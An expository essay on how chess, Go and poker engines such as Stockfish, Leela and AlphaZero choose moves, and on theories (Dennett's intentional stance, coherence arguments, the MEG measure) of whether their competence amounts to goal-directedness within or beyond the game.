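# What Chess, Go and Poker Programs Show About Whether Competence Implies Goal-Directedness

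## The dispute and how game engines choose their moves

A game engine is a computer program that chooses moves in one game. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela) play chess, KataGo plays Go, and Pluribus plays poker. Chess programs overtook the best humans in the years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and Go programs followed about two decades later. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have since used these programs to argue about whether a very competent system must also be pursuing a goal. Competence here means how reliably a system reaches good results, regardless of what goes on inside it.

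In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, argued in *The Problem* that the chess engine Stockfish already shows goal-oriented behaviour, because nothing an opponent does will make it stop playing to win. By MIRI's definition, a system's behaviour is goal-oriented if it "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome", whether or not it has human-like desires or emotions. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Chess bots do not have goals*, accepts that a chess bot optimises winning, or some proxy for it, among the legal moves, but denies that "trying to win" describes anything else about the bot.

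So the two sides agree about what happens on the board. Much of their remaining disagreement arises because people use the word "goal" for three different claims about an engine. Each claim requires different evidence, and one can be true of an engine without the others being true.

The weakest claim is that an engine is goal-directed within the game, meaning that we can predict its legal moves well by supposing it is trying to win. Say Stockfish has built up an attack on Black's king, and Black defuses it by forcing a trade of queens. Stockfish then pushes a spare pawn towards promotion. The attack and the pawn advance are very different kinds of play, but an observer who assumes Stockfish is trying to win will expect both. The evidence on this claim includes game records, match results, and tests that put an engine in strange positions or against opponents built to provoke its mistakes.

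A represented goal is a part of the engine's internal computation that stands for an outcome and steers the engine's choices towards it. For example, a pattern of activity in Leela's neural network would be a candidate if it appeared whenever a forced checkmate was available and erasing it made the network choose a different move. Game records are weak evidence of a represented goal, because a gigantic table of memorised replies could produce the same moves without one. Useful evidence comes from the program's source code and, if the engine is a neural network, from experiments that read or alter its internal activity.

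An engine is goal-directed beyond the game if it acts on things outside the legal moves in order to win, for example by slowing down its opponent's computer or stopping its operator from switching it off in a won position. Win rates don't measure this. The relevant evidence is which inputs and outputs the builders gave the engine, and how it responds to events that the rules of the game don't cover. According to the developers' announcement of Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the program prints an error message and immediately shuts down when it receives an invalid position or command. The developers wrote that response by hand, so it isn't evidence of what training produces, but it is very different from trying to keep the game going.

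### Minimax search and Stockfish

How an engine picks a move matters for all three claims. In a typical chess position, the player to move has twenty or more legal moves, and the opponent has about as many replies to each. Programmers call the branching set of possible continuations the game tree. At twenty moves a turn, there are 160,000 possible sequences after four turns and about ten trillion after ten. No computer can follow them all to the end of the game, so an engine stops at some depth and uses a rule called the evaluation function to estimate who stands better. By convention, the estimate is measured in pawns, and positive numbers favour White.

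A simple game tree might be two moves deep, with one move by White and one by Black. White can capture a defended knight with the queen or move a rook to an open file. This example includes only two Black replies to each move, to keep the tree small.

| White's move | Black's reply | Evaluation after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | Black recaptures, winning the queen | −6 |
| Queen takes knight | Black overlooks it and pushes a pawn | +3 |
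| Rook to the open file | Black opposes it with a rook | +0.2 |
| Rook to the open file | Black pushes a pawn | +0.5 |

Black chooses second and prefers low numbers, so the queen capture is worth −6, the smaller of −6 and +3, and the rook move is worth +0.2, the smaller of +0.2 and +0.5. White plays the rook move because its value is higher. The best outcome in the tree, +3, does not affect the choice, because White can reach it only if Black plays badly. This method is called minimax search. The program maximises on its own turns, minimises on the opponent's, and passes the values up from the bottom of the tree to the present position, repeating the same two operations at each level of a deeper tree.

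A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning makes the method practical. Suppose the engine has already examined the rook move and scored it +0.2. It then examines the queen capture, and the first reply it checks scores −6. It can stop examining the capture there, because the capture is already worse than the rook move and Black's other replies could only lower its value. The shortcut gives the same answer as a full search with less computation.

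The real program adds a great deal to this basic design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of Stockfish that won the 2016 computer chess championship. That version searched about 70 million positions a second, looking further ahead in promising lines than in unpromising ones. Before evaluating a position, it played out any available captures. It then scored the position with a weighted sum of features that people had chosen, such as material, pawn structure and king safety.

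Stockfish no longer uses a handcrafted evaluation. Its developers removed it in version 16.1, in 2024, and a neural network now does all the evaluation. For version 19, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish's evaluation is therefore learned too, partly from Leela, and the familiar contrast between Stockfish as the engine people wrote and Leela as the engine that taught itself holds only for the search.

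*The Problem* emphasizes that Stockfish changes its plans at once when an opponent interferes. Stockfish does this because it runs its search again from the new position every turn. It can reuse stored evaluations, but it has no commitment to last turn's plan that it would need to abandon. This explanation is compatible with MIRI's definition, which concerns only behaviour. Someone who uses "goal" to mean something represented inside the engine will also want to know which part of the calculation represents winning. In Stockfish, the obvious candidate is the score attached to checkmate, which the search passes up the tree like any other number.

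### Monte Carlo tree search: AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced in 2017, works differently. Its neural network takes in the current position and the seven before it and gives two outputs. The policy output assigns each legal move a probability, roughly how likely the move is to deserve attention. The value output estimates the result of the game as a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Engineers often speak of a policy network and a value network, though in AlphaZero and Leela the two share most of their layers.

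The network guides Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a game tree one position at a time. Each cycle has four steps.

In the selection step, the program walks down the tree it has built so far. At every position it favours moves that have a high average value from earlier cycles, a high policy probability, and few visits. A common formula for weighing these against each other is

score = average value + c × policy probability × √(total visits to all moves here) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

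where c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. Let c be 1, and suppose the program has run 100 cycles from the present position. Sixty of them went to a knight move, which has an average value of 0.30 and a policy probability of 0.40. Ten went to a rook move, with an average of 0.25 and a probability of 0.20. The knight move scores 0.30 + 0.40 × 10 ÷ 61, or about 0.37. The rook move scores 0.25 + 0.20 × 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.43. Provided the remaining moves score lower, the program follows the rook move, which looks slightly worse so far but which it has hardly examined.

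It then chooses a move for Black in the same way, from Black's point of view, and continues down the tree until it reaches a position it has not stored. It adds that position to the tree, which is the expansion step. To evaluate the position, the program runs the network on it once. The policy output gives starting probabilities for the moves from that position, and the value output gives the estimate, say +0.8 for White. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs, which finished the game with random moves at this point to see who won. AlphaZero uses the network's estimate instead.

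In the backup step, the program adds one visit to every move on the path and includes the new estimate in each move's average, reversing the sign for Black's moves. The rook move now has eleven visits and an average of (10 × 0.25 + 0.8) ÷ 11, or 0.30, and the next cycle will examine it again. If the estimate had been −0.85, the average would have dropped to 0.15 and the next cycle would have returned to the knight move.

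After hundreds or thousands of cycles, the program plays the move with the most visits. This works because the program keeps returning to a move only if it still looks good as the tree beneath it grows.

An average differs from a minimax value because it includes Black's poor replies as well as the good ones. The selection step reduces the difference by directing most of Black's visits to Black's best replies, so the average moves towards the minimax value as the cycles accumulate. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging has an advantage when a neural network supplies the estimates. The network's occasional large errors tend to cancel out in an average, whereas minimax tends to carry the largest of them to the top of the tree. The network also lets the program search more selectively. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth of Stockfish's number.

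Leela is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, and KataGo applies the same general recipe to Go. (Poker programs cannot use it as it stands, because the players do not see each other's cards.)

### Self-play

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules but no human games. Its network started with random parameters, so its first games were nonsense. AlphaZero played against itself, using the tree search to choose moves for both sides, and each finished game produced two kinds of training data.

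One lesson is for the value output. The game ends in a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training nudges the estimate v for every position in the game towards z. The other is for the policy output. If the search spent 600 of its 800 cycles on one move, 120 on a second and 80 on a third, training nudges the policy towards the probabilities 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. Silver and colleagues write the quantity to be minimised as

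loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here π is the list of visit shares from the search, p is the list of policy probabilities, and θ stands for the network's parameters. The last term only discourages very large parameters, and its c is not the constant in the selection formula. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the same two targets for Leela.

The loop keeps improving the network because the network plays better with search than without it. The policy learns to choose, without searching, the moves that the search needed 800 cycles to find. The next search starts from that better first guess, so its visit counts give the policy stronger play to learn from. AlphaZero's chess training ran for nine hours and 44 million games, on about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. After about four hours, it was playing better than the 2016 version of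 Stockfish. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the finished program won 28 games and drew 72.

The formula trains such a network to win only indirectly, although the network is commonly described as "trained to win". The result of the game appears only in the value term, which trains the value output to predict the result rather than bring it about. The policy term rewards resemblance to the search. Results shape the value estimates, which shape the search's visit counts, which in turn shape the policy. The search is the most plainly goal-directed part of AlphaZero, since its objective is the expected result of the game.

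A network can also learn all this without playing. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) avoided the heavy computation of generating new games by training a recent Leela network on a fixed collection. An earlier Leela network had played those games against itself, with search, in 2024, and the new network learned to predict their visit counts and results.

### Playing without search

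Once trained, some of these networks play strongly without tree search. A program can play whichever move the policy output ranks first, which takes a single run of the network. Or it can use the value output to score the position after each legal move and play the move that leads to the best score.

Monroe and colleagues measured both on the Elo scale, chess's standard rating system, in which a player with a 200-point lead is expected to score about 75% of the available points. In their tournament of search-free programs, the Leela network was rated 2374 when it played from its policy output and 2466 when it played from its value output. An earlier search-free network from Google DeepMind, with 270 million parameters, was rated 2299.

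It is hard to say how strong that is in human terms. The DeepMind network had a rating of 2895 against people playing fast games on the website Lichess, almost 600 points higher than its rating against other programs. Papers on such networks often call them "grandmaster-level". *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) compares the two ratings and uses "master" instead, on the grounds that the stronger term "outruns the evidence". Nobody disputes that the network plays far better than an ordinary club player.

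The same paper points out that Leela's policy network was trained on different kinds of positions from those it reaches when it plays without search. It learned by imitating a search, on positions the search had reached. Without search, it makes weaker moves that lead to other kinds of positions, and its training never scored it on winning from those. The training therefore selected for copying a player that calculates, whatever a search-free network is doing. The network may have learned some of that calculation too, since researchers have found that its internal computations use information about future moves.

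Search still adds a great deal of strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine trained on a small budget. Its rating was 1,658 when it played from its policy output alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which take under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The gains shrink as the search deepens, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. Nearly half of the engine's rating therefore comes from a procedure that a programmer could write in a page or two. Anyone looking for the source of its competence, or for a goal, has to examine the search as well as the network.

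### How strong the engines are now

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which volunteer testers maintain. On 19 April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on the list for longer games. Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human, was rated 2804 in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Taken at face value, the 848-point gap means Carlsen would score less than one point in a hundred games against Stockfish. Stockfish is clearly stronger, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain because the two ratings come from separate pools of players, and engines now get their ratings almost entirely from playing each other. Pohl (2026), who runs his own rating list, considers human Elo figures for engines so unrealistic that he labels his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo.

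Stockfish also won the most recent season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which ran from January to April 2026. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that it beat a newcomer called Reckless by 59 points to 41, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. It was Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row. The African Chess Confederation explained in its coverage of an earlier season that engines had become too good for balanced openings to separate them, so the organisers start games from positions that favour one side, and the engines take turns playing that side. Many of Stockfish's losses presumably came when it had the worse side.

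Stockfish's lead is narrow in places. Leela has won three of the championship's side events ahead of Stockfish, one knockout cup and two Swiss tournaments, with networks of the kind that Monroe and colleagues describe. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game, Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rated Reckless at 4101 and Stockfish 18 at 4093, a difference smaller than the margin of error. CCRL was only beginning to test Stockfish 19 at the time. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 44 points over version 18.

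## Theory: when a player can be said to have a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. Someone taking the physical stance traces the electrical currents through the circuits, while someone taking the design stance follows the program's instructions by hand. An ordinary opponent takes the intentional stance: they work out the best move for a player who has the computer's information and wants to win under the rules of chess, and expect the computer to make that move. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict by reading the code, so the intentional stance was the only practical one.

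Predicting a machine's moves by asking what a rational player would do requires assigning it a goal, or several weighted goals such as checkmate, winning pieces and defence. It also requires knowing the machine's constraints and having some idea of what information it has. This method goes wrong where the machine's design has a weakness. Someone who knows that a program misjudges blocked positions will predict its play there better by considering its design than by assuming it plays rationally.

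Dennett thinks it is misplaced to doubt whether the computer "really" has desires. In his view, ascribing a goal to the computer means claiming that the ascription explains and predicts its behaviour, and an opponent will make the same predictions whether they speak of its desires or its "goal-specifications". He also calls the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial", because it only plays chess. By roughly Dennett's criterion, a program is goal-directed within a game if ascribing a goal to it explains and predicts which legal moves it makes.

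Ascribing a goal to something must improve our predictions of its behaviour, or the criterion would apply to everything. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, considers the lectern he is speaking from. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because his audience could already predict that without the ascription. Ascribing a goal to a chess player improves prediction a great deal. A typical position offers many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, so assuming that the player is trying to win rules out most moves even when it doesn't identify the exact one.

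A thermostat falls between the two. The intentional stance predicts its behavior, but anyone who understands the mechanism can predict it without the stance. Dennett also points out that the same device could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it to a different sensor and valve, so it is hard to say that its internal states are about heat. The more ways a system has of sensing and acting, the fewer such substitutions are possible. Chess engines are very competent, but they resemble the thermostat in this respect. An engine receives and sends moves as short strings of text, and nothing inside it would change if those strings described some other activity with the same rules.

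Dennett distinguishes the claim that behaviour shows a real pattern, which an observer can capture by ascribing a goal, from the claim that a matching structure inside the system produces that pattern. He thinks that in people the evidence is overwhelming for the behavioural pattern but much weaker for the matching structure.

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrates the gap between competence and goal-directedness with two tic-tac-toe programs. One uses minimax search and the other looks up each reply in a large table, but they make identical moves. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax program, given the new rule, still plays perfectly, while the lookup program loses to any sensible opponent. Shah suggests that a goal should predict what a system does in new circumstances as well as familiar ones.

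Real engines would give mixed results. If a programmer reversed the score for checkmate in Stockfish and changed nothing else, the search would avoid giving mate whenever mate was within its depth. But the neural network would still rate positions by the ordinary rules, so Stockfish would keep building winning attacks and avoid mate only near the end. The same change would not affect a policy network playing without search.

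### Coherence arguments

Decision theory offers another way to say when an agent has a goal. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are gambles that assign a probability to each possible outcome. They assumed four things about its preferences. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). If it ranks B between A and C, it finds some gamble on A and C as good as B (continuity). If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble on A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A (independence).

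They proved from these assumptions that there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

An engine that maximises expected game result meets the four conditions by construction in its preferences over results. AlphaZero's scale puts a draw halfway between a win and a loss, so a certain draw has the same value as a coin toss between the two. A human who needs a win in the last round of a tournament would much rather have the coin toss. Both preferences satisfy the theorem's conditions. AlphaZero's designers determined its preference when they chose the value of a draw.

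A coherence argument is an argument that an agent should satisfy conditions like these because otherwise it will follow a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and in some cases is certain to do better. The usual example is a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and who will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps, this person has the original drink again and three pennies fewer. Some writers on AI risk went further. They inferred that a very capable system would not waste resources like this, so it would act as a utility maximiser and therefore pursue goals.

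In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (December 2018), Shah disputes the last step by showing that any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns utility 1 to every complete history in which the system does what it would in fact do at each point, and 0 to every other history.

Even a chess program that always plays the alphabetically first legal move maximises some utility function. If the utility of a game is 1 when the program follows its rule throughout and 0 when it deviates, the program maximises utility perfectly, though it loses to almost everybody. The research group AI Impacts points out in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that since coherence excludes no behaviour, it can't imply goal-directed behaviour, unless "goal-directed" covers everything a system might do.

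Shah's construction has the same defect as the story about the lectern, in that someone must already know the behaviour to write down the goal. So it is true but uninformative that Stockfish maximises some utility function. The description is informative because the function is short, concerns the result of the game, and predicts moves that nobody has seen yet, none of which follows from the theorem.

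Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence arguments don't logically rule out any behaviour, but thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from this, because an argument can leave every behaviour possible and still give reason to expect some much more than others. An observer who can invent a utility function to fit a system's behaviour also hasn't shown that the system is internally coherent.

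Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for about what $5 would have bought. If the program internally prefers better memberships and more money, but weighs them inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though an outsider could insist that it prefers exactly this sequence. The program then has a reason to correct itself, if it can. Its makers have a similar reason to correct it, and a more consistent rival would have an advantage over it.

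Grace expects such corrections to leave a system close to where it started but less conflicted. A creature that will trade between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on something like twelve, and is unlikely to end up with an unrelated goal. It will then pursue much the same ends more forcefully, because it no longer spends effort undoing its own work. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward consistency is. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and the argument may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences.

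Training puts this kind of pressure on an engine, although a finished engine does not revise itself. Suppose a value network rates a position at +0.4 and its left-right mirror image at +0.1, with castling no longer possible in either. Correct play leads to the same result in both, so at least one estimate is wrong. Researchers have found inconsistencies of this sort in Leela. Such errors make the network less accurate in training and sometimes lose the engine a game, so training tends to reduce them. By Grace's reasoning about the coloured balls, this should make the engine evaluate positions more consistently, but nothing in that reasoning suggests that it would start to care about the computer it runs on.

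Grace and Shah disagree less than their titles suggest. Grace starts with a system that already has something like preferences about outcomes and asks how pressure will change it. Shah asks whether intelligence alone guarantees such preferences. In game engines, the designers supplied them by choosing the game result as the objective.

A later forum post, *There are no coherence theorems*, challenges the idea that anyone who breaks the conditions can be exploited. The most disputed condition is completeness. A player might be unable to rank two options, even after one is slightly improved, and could still avoid a sure loss by never accepting anything worse than what it has already turned down. This matters more for people, and perhaps for future AI systems, than for engines, which can rank any two positions because they give each one a single number.

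### Measuring how well a goal predicts moves

Dennett's criterion is a matter of degree, but he gave no way to measure it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) provides a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

The calculation starts with a utility function that a player might be pursuing. For each average utility that some way of playing could achieve, the modeller finds the most random way of playing that achieves exactly that average. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) This produces a family of model players, ranging from perfect to perversely bad, whose choices reflect the utility function and are otherwise as random as possible. The modeller picks the one that best predicts the real player's moves, and records how much better its predictions are than a blind guess:

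MEG = the highest average, over the model players m, of log m(move played) − log(1 ÷ number of legal moves)

with the terms added up over all the player's decisions. When there is only one decision, each model player chooses a move with probability proportional to exp(β × utility of the move). The number β describes how reliably it picks good moves. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play.

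In a position with four legal moves, one of which wins, the utility is 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. An engine plays the winning move 90% of the time and each of the others 3.33% of the time. The model player that best predicts the engine has β = log 27, or about 3.3, which gives exactly those probabilities. A blind guess gives every move 25%. When the engine plays the winning move, the model's advantage over the guess is log(0.9 ÷ 0.25), or 1.28. When the engine plays another move, the advantage is log(0.0333 ÷ 0.25), or −2.01. The average advantage is 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.1 × 2.01, or about 0.95 nats, where the nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

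MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score for a decision lies between 0 and the logarithm of the number of options, which here is log 4, or 1.39. A player who chooses at random scores 0, and one who always makes the only best move scores the maximum. The limit grows with the number of decisions, because a longer game gives more chances to see whether the goal predicts anything. Forty decisions with thirty legal moves each would allow a score of up to 136 nats.

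The score also stays the same if the modeller multiplies the utilities by any number except zero or adds a constant to them. This improves on the way people often use the older method that MEG adapts. If the modeller fixed β at 1, the predicted chance that the engine finds the winning move would be 48% with a win worth 1 and 71% with a win worth 2. MEG avoids this problem by considering every value of β and keeping the best.

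The invariance holds for negative multipliers too. Multiplying by −1 turns wins into losses, so a player who tries to lose can score as high as one who tries to win. Suppose one of the four moves wins, two draw and one loses. A player who always picks the losing move scores the full 1.39. (If three moves lose and one wins, a player who always avoids the win scores only 0.29, since the goal doesn't predict which losing move the player will choose.) MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the result is to have come about by accident. They mention that anyone who dislikes it can simply put a minus sign on the score of any player who does worse than random.

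### Competence enters the score by definition

Suppose the engine in the example put its remaining 10% on a single bad move instead of spreading it over three. Its play would be more predictable, but its score would still be 0.95. In the settings for which MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms, a player's moves affect the score for a known utility function only through the average utility they earn. Their formula for how predictive accuracy changes with β shows this. The slope is the player's average utility minus the model player's, so it depends on nothing else about the player.

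A chess engine's MEG for winning against a given opponent is its average result against that opponent, rescaled, at least if it plays better than random. On this measure, competence in the game implies goal-directedness within the game, but only by definition, so finding that Stockfish has a high MEG for winning would add nothing to knowing that it wins.

MEG gives weak players low scores. A beginner who badly wants to win but finds the winning move only 30% of the time scores about 0.006 nats, almost the same as someone moving pieces at random. Because MEG can't distinguish lack of skill from lack of interest, some work on language models first estimates the models' abilities and then measures how fully they use them.

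Even perfect play can score low when the goal is easy. MacDermott and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent that walks across a small grid towards a goal region beside a cliff. With a goal one square long, the best policy scored 37.8. When they extended the goal to four squares, the best policy for the new task scored 18.9. Then they had a program search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, and the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the one the experimenters had set. Something similar should happen in a chess position where twenty of thirty legal moves keep the win. An engine that always plays one of the twenty scores 0.41 for winning, and a more specific goal, such as winning quickly, might predict its moves better.

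### Outcomes that no move affects

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a player can't be goal-directed towards an outcome it can't influence. For example, the engine that finds the winning move 90% of the time scores zero for goal-directedness towards tomorrow's weather. When the player's decisions don't affect an outcome, every way of playing gives the same average utility. The only model player left is the most random one, which chooses uniformly. Its predictions are no better than blind guesses, so the score is zero.

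Whether this result applies to goals beyond the game depends on what the modeller includes in the model. Suppose the engine's operator leaves the computer on after a win and turns it off after any other result. If the modeller includes only the moves and the game result and treats the off-switch as unrelated, the score for staying on is 0. If the modeller adds the link from the result to the switch, the winning move also keeps the computer on, and the same engine scores 0.95.

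The 0.95 doesn't show that the engine is trying to protect itself, because the engine played a legal move that happened to have two effects. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the later outcome can't score higher than the earlier one if each is scored with its best utility function. Here the result of the game comes before the switch, so it accounts for the moves at least as well as the switch does.

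To tell whether the engine's goal is winning or staying on, someone has to change the circumstances. If the operator now turns the computer off after a win and leaves it on otherwise, an engine that keeps playing the winning move still scores 0.95 for winning but −0.95 for staying on, where the minus sign means it does worse than random. Shah's reversal of the tic-tac-toe rules works in much the same way, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that this kind of intervention might separate true goals from ones that merely coincide with them in familiar situations. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) also proposes tests based on intervention, to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one.

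A modeller can also include too much in the utility function. If utility can depend on the player's own moves, every deterministic player gets the maximum score. The alphabetical chess program would then count as perfectly pursuing alphabetical play, which is the same problem as Shah's trivial utility function. MEG avoids this problem only if the modeller defines utility over something other than the moves, such as game results.

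Laurent Orseau and colleagues dealt with trivial goals differently in *Agents and Devices* (2018), by penalising complicated goals. As MacDermott and colleagues summarise the method, it uses Bayesian inference to estimate the probability that a system is an agent rather than "just a device". Under the agent hypothesis, the system nearly always takes the best action for some utility function and occasionally acts at random. Each additional bit needed to write down a utility function halves its starting probability. If a function took 100 more bits than a simpler one but made each observed move twice as probable, it would need 100 moves to become as probable as the simpler one.

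MEG compares a goal only with chance, and many things that are not agents behave more predictably than chance. Orseau and colleagues instead compare the goal with a description of the system as a device. The alphabetical program has a very short description as a device, and the utility function that fits it has to contain the same rule, so treating it as an agent gains nothing. Stockfish's moves are much easier to summarise as attempts to win at chess than as a list of responses to positions. The method still uses only behaviour, so it could not distinguish Shah's two tic-tac-toe players under the ordinary rules. The ideal version of its simplicity measure also cannot be computed exactly, and practical versions depend on the language used to write the descriptions.

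### Whether the measurement is objective

All these methods require someone to choose the variables, the candidate goals and the alternative to compare them with. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score reflects how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property the system has by itself.

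Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less damaging to MEG than they suppose. In one, a mouse wanders in a grid that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so they say that random wandering counts as optimal pursuit of it, and that on MEG's definition an agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But the mouse's MEG score is zero. They acknowledge this in a footnote and answer that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The behaviours score equally because none of them provides any evidence of a goal. In another example, every path leads into a black hole. They think the verdict depends on how one formalises the mouse's choices, but if all paths have the same utility, the score for that utility is zero on either formalisation. The same applies to a chess position in which every legal move allows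 checkmate.

Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A tennis player might be trying to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. Go has the same ambiguity, because a game can be won by half a point or by fifty. Suppose a Go program has four moves available. One wins by twenty points, one wins by half a point, and two lose. MEG gives the following scores to two programs.

| Program | Score for "win" | Score for "win by ten points or more" |
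|---|---|---|
| Always plays the twenty-point win | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Plays each winning move half the time | 0.69 | 0.14 |

The measure favours winning by a large margin as the goal of one program and simply winning as the goal of the other. Observers can tell two possible goals apart from a program's moves only if the goals lead to different moves in some situation they have looked at. Otherwise, they have to find a new situation or look inside the program.

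Rajcic and Søgaard are also pessimistic about finding goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a general detector to work. The test was hard, since two networks can do the same calculation with completely different weights. The result provides little evidence about whether researchers can find a represented goal in one particular network by watching its activity as it plays.

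They also object that these models represent the agent as acting alone in an environment that doesn't respond to it strategically. Once two agents reason about each other, the calculation quickly becomes intractable. With chess engines, a modeller can largely avoid this problem by holding the opponent's program fixed and treating its replies as part of the environment. The resulting score then applies to the engine against that particular opponent, and could change against another.

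Dennett made the best reply to the general objection decades earlier. He grants that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but insists that the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective". The number that modellers get for a given engine depends only on the variables, utility function and opponent they choose, not on what they think about machines and desires. Chess ratings are relative in a similar way, and people still learn something true from them about who will beat whom. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say they are open to treating the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings.

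Their warning matters most for claims about what engines do beyond the game. People rarely dispute the variables within the game, because the rules define the legal moves and results. Outside the game, a modeller who includes no link from an engine's moves to the off-switch will find no goal-directedness towards the off-switch, whatever the engine is like. Anyone can check whether such a link exists by examining the engine and its computer, without settling what a goal is.

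## Construction: what an engine can perceive, change and be rewarded for

A chess engine such as Stockfish relies on a second program, the host, to display the game, keep time and enforce the rules. The two exchange short lines of text, usually in the Universal Chess Interface (UCI) format, and these lines are nearly all of the engine's intended contact with the outside world.

The host sends the engine a position, normally as the starting position followed by every move so far. It then sends a command to start searching, along with the time left on both clocks or a fixed limit, such as a number of positions to examine. Stockfish needs the list of moves to recognise a draw by repetition, so *Chess bots do not have goals* exaggerates, in Stockfish's case, when it claims that a bot doesn't even know that successive boards belong to the same game. But Stockfish receives no information about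 who its opponent is, what is at stake, or what other programs are running.

While it searches, the engine reports its progress, and at the end it sends a single move, such as "e2e4". It can't resign or offer a draw, because UCI has no message for either. Hosts that resign on an engine's behalf do so based on the score it reports.

Between moves, Stockfish keeps a table of positions it has already evaluated and statistics on which moves worked well in earlier searches. Leela can keep the part of its search tree that follows from the moves played. The operator sets how much memory this stored data can use, and the host normally sends a command to clear it before a new game. Playing does not change the file that holds the network's parameters.

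UCI has no message for the result either. After checkmate, the host records the score and sends the engine no further requests. A lost game can affect Stockfish's later play only if its developers use that game to improve a later version.

This lack of feedback is a weak reason to doubt that a bot is "trying to win", although the forum post offers it as one. A student who sits an exam and never learns the mark was still trying to pass. Without feedback an engine can't learn from its games, but it can still search for checkmate in the one it is playing.

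The post's other observations follow more directly from the interface. One is that a chess bot doesn't react when its opponent makes an illegal move. Suppose a human opponent puts an extra queen on the board and a careless host passes on the new position. Stockfish will look for the best move against two queens, because nothing in its input indicates that the opponent cheated. If the host instead sends the illegal move as part of the move list, a current version can at most treat it as faulty input and shut down.

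A bot doesn't look for more games either. No message asks for one, and between games the engine waits for text without computing anything.

Switching the engine off works the same way. UCI has one command that tells the engine to stop searching and give its best move so far, and another that tells it to exit. Programmers wrote the engine's responses to both. Every point in Stockfish's search tree is a chess position, so none represents the program being shut down, and the search can't assign that outcome a value or compare it with others. The search tree also leaves out the clock. An engine that runs out of time loses, but Stockfish avoids this through a separate routine that decides how long to search, without considering a loss on time as a possible continuation.

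### Where the objective sits

In Stockfish, winning appears explicitly in one small part of the search code, the rule for finished games. If the player to move has no legal move, the position gets a very large negative score for that player if they are in check, and the score for a draw if they are not. The penalty is slightly smaller for a mate further away, so the search ranks a quick mate above a slow one and a late defeat above an early one.

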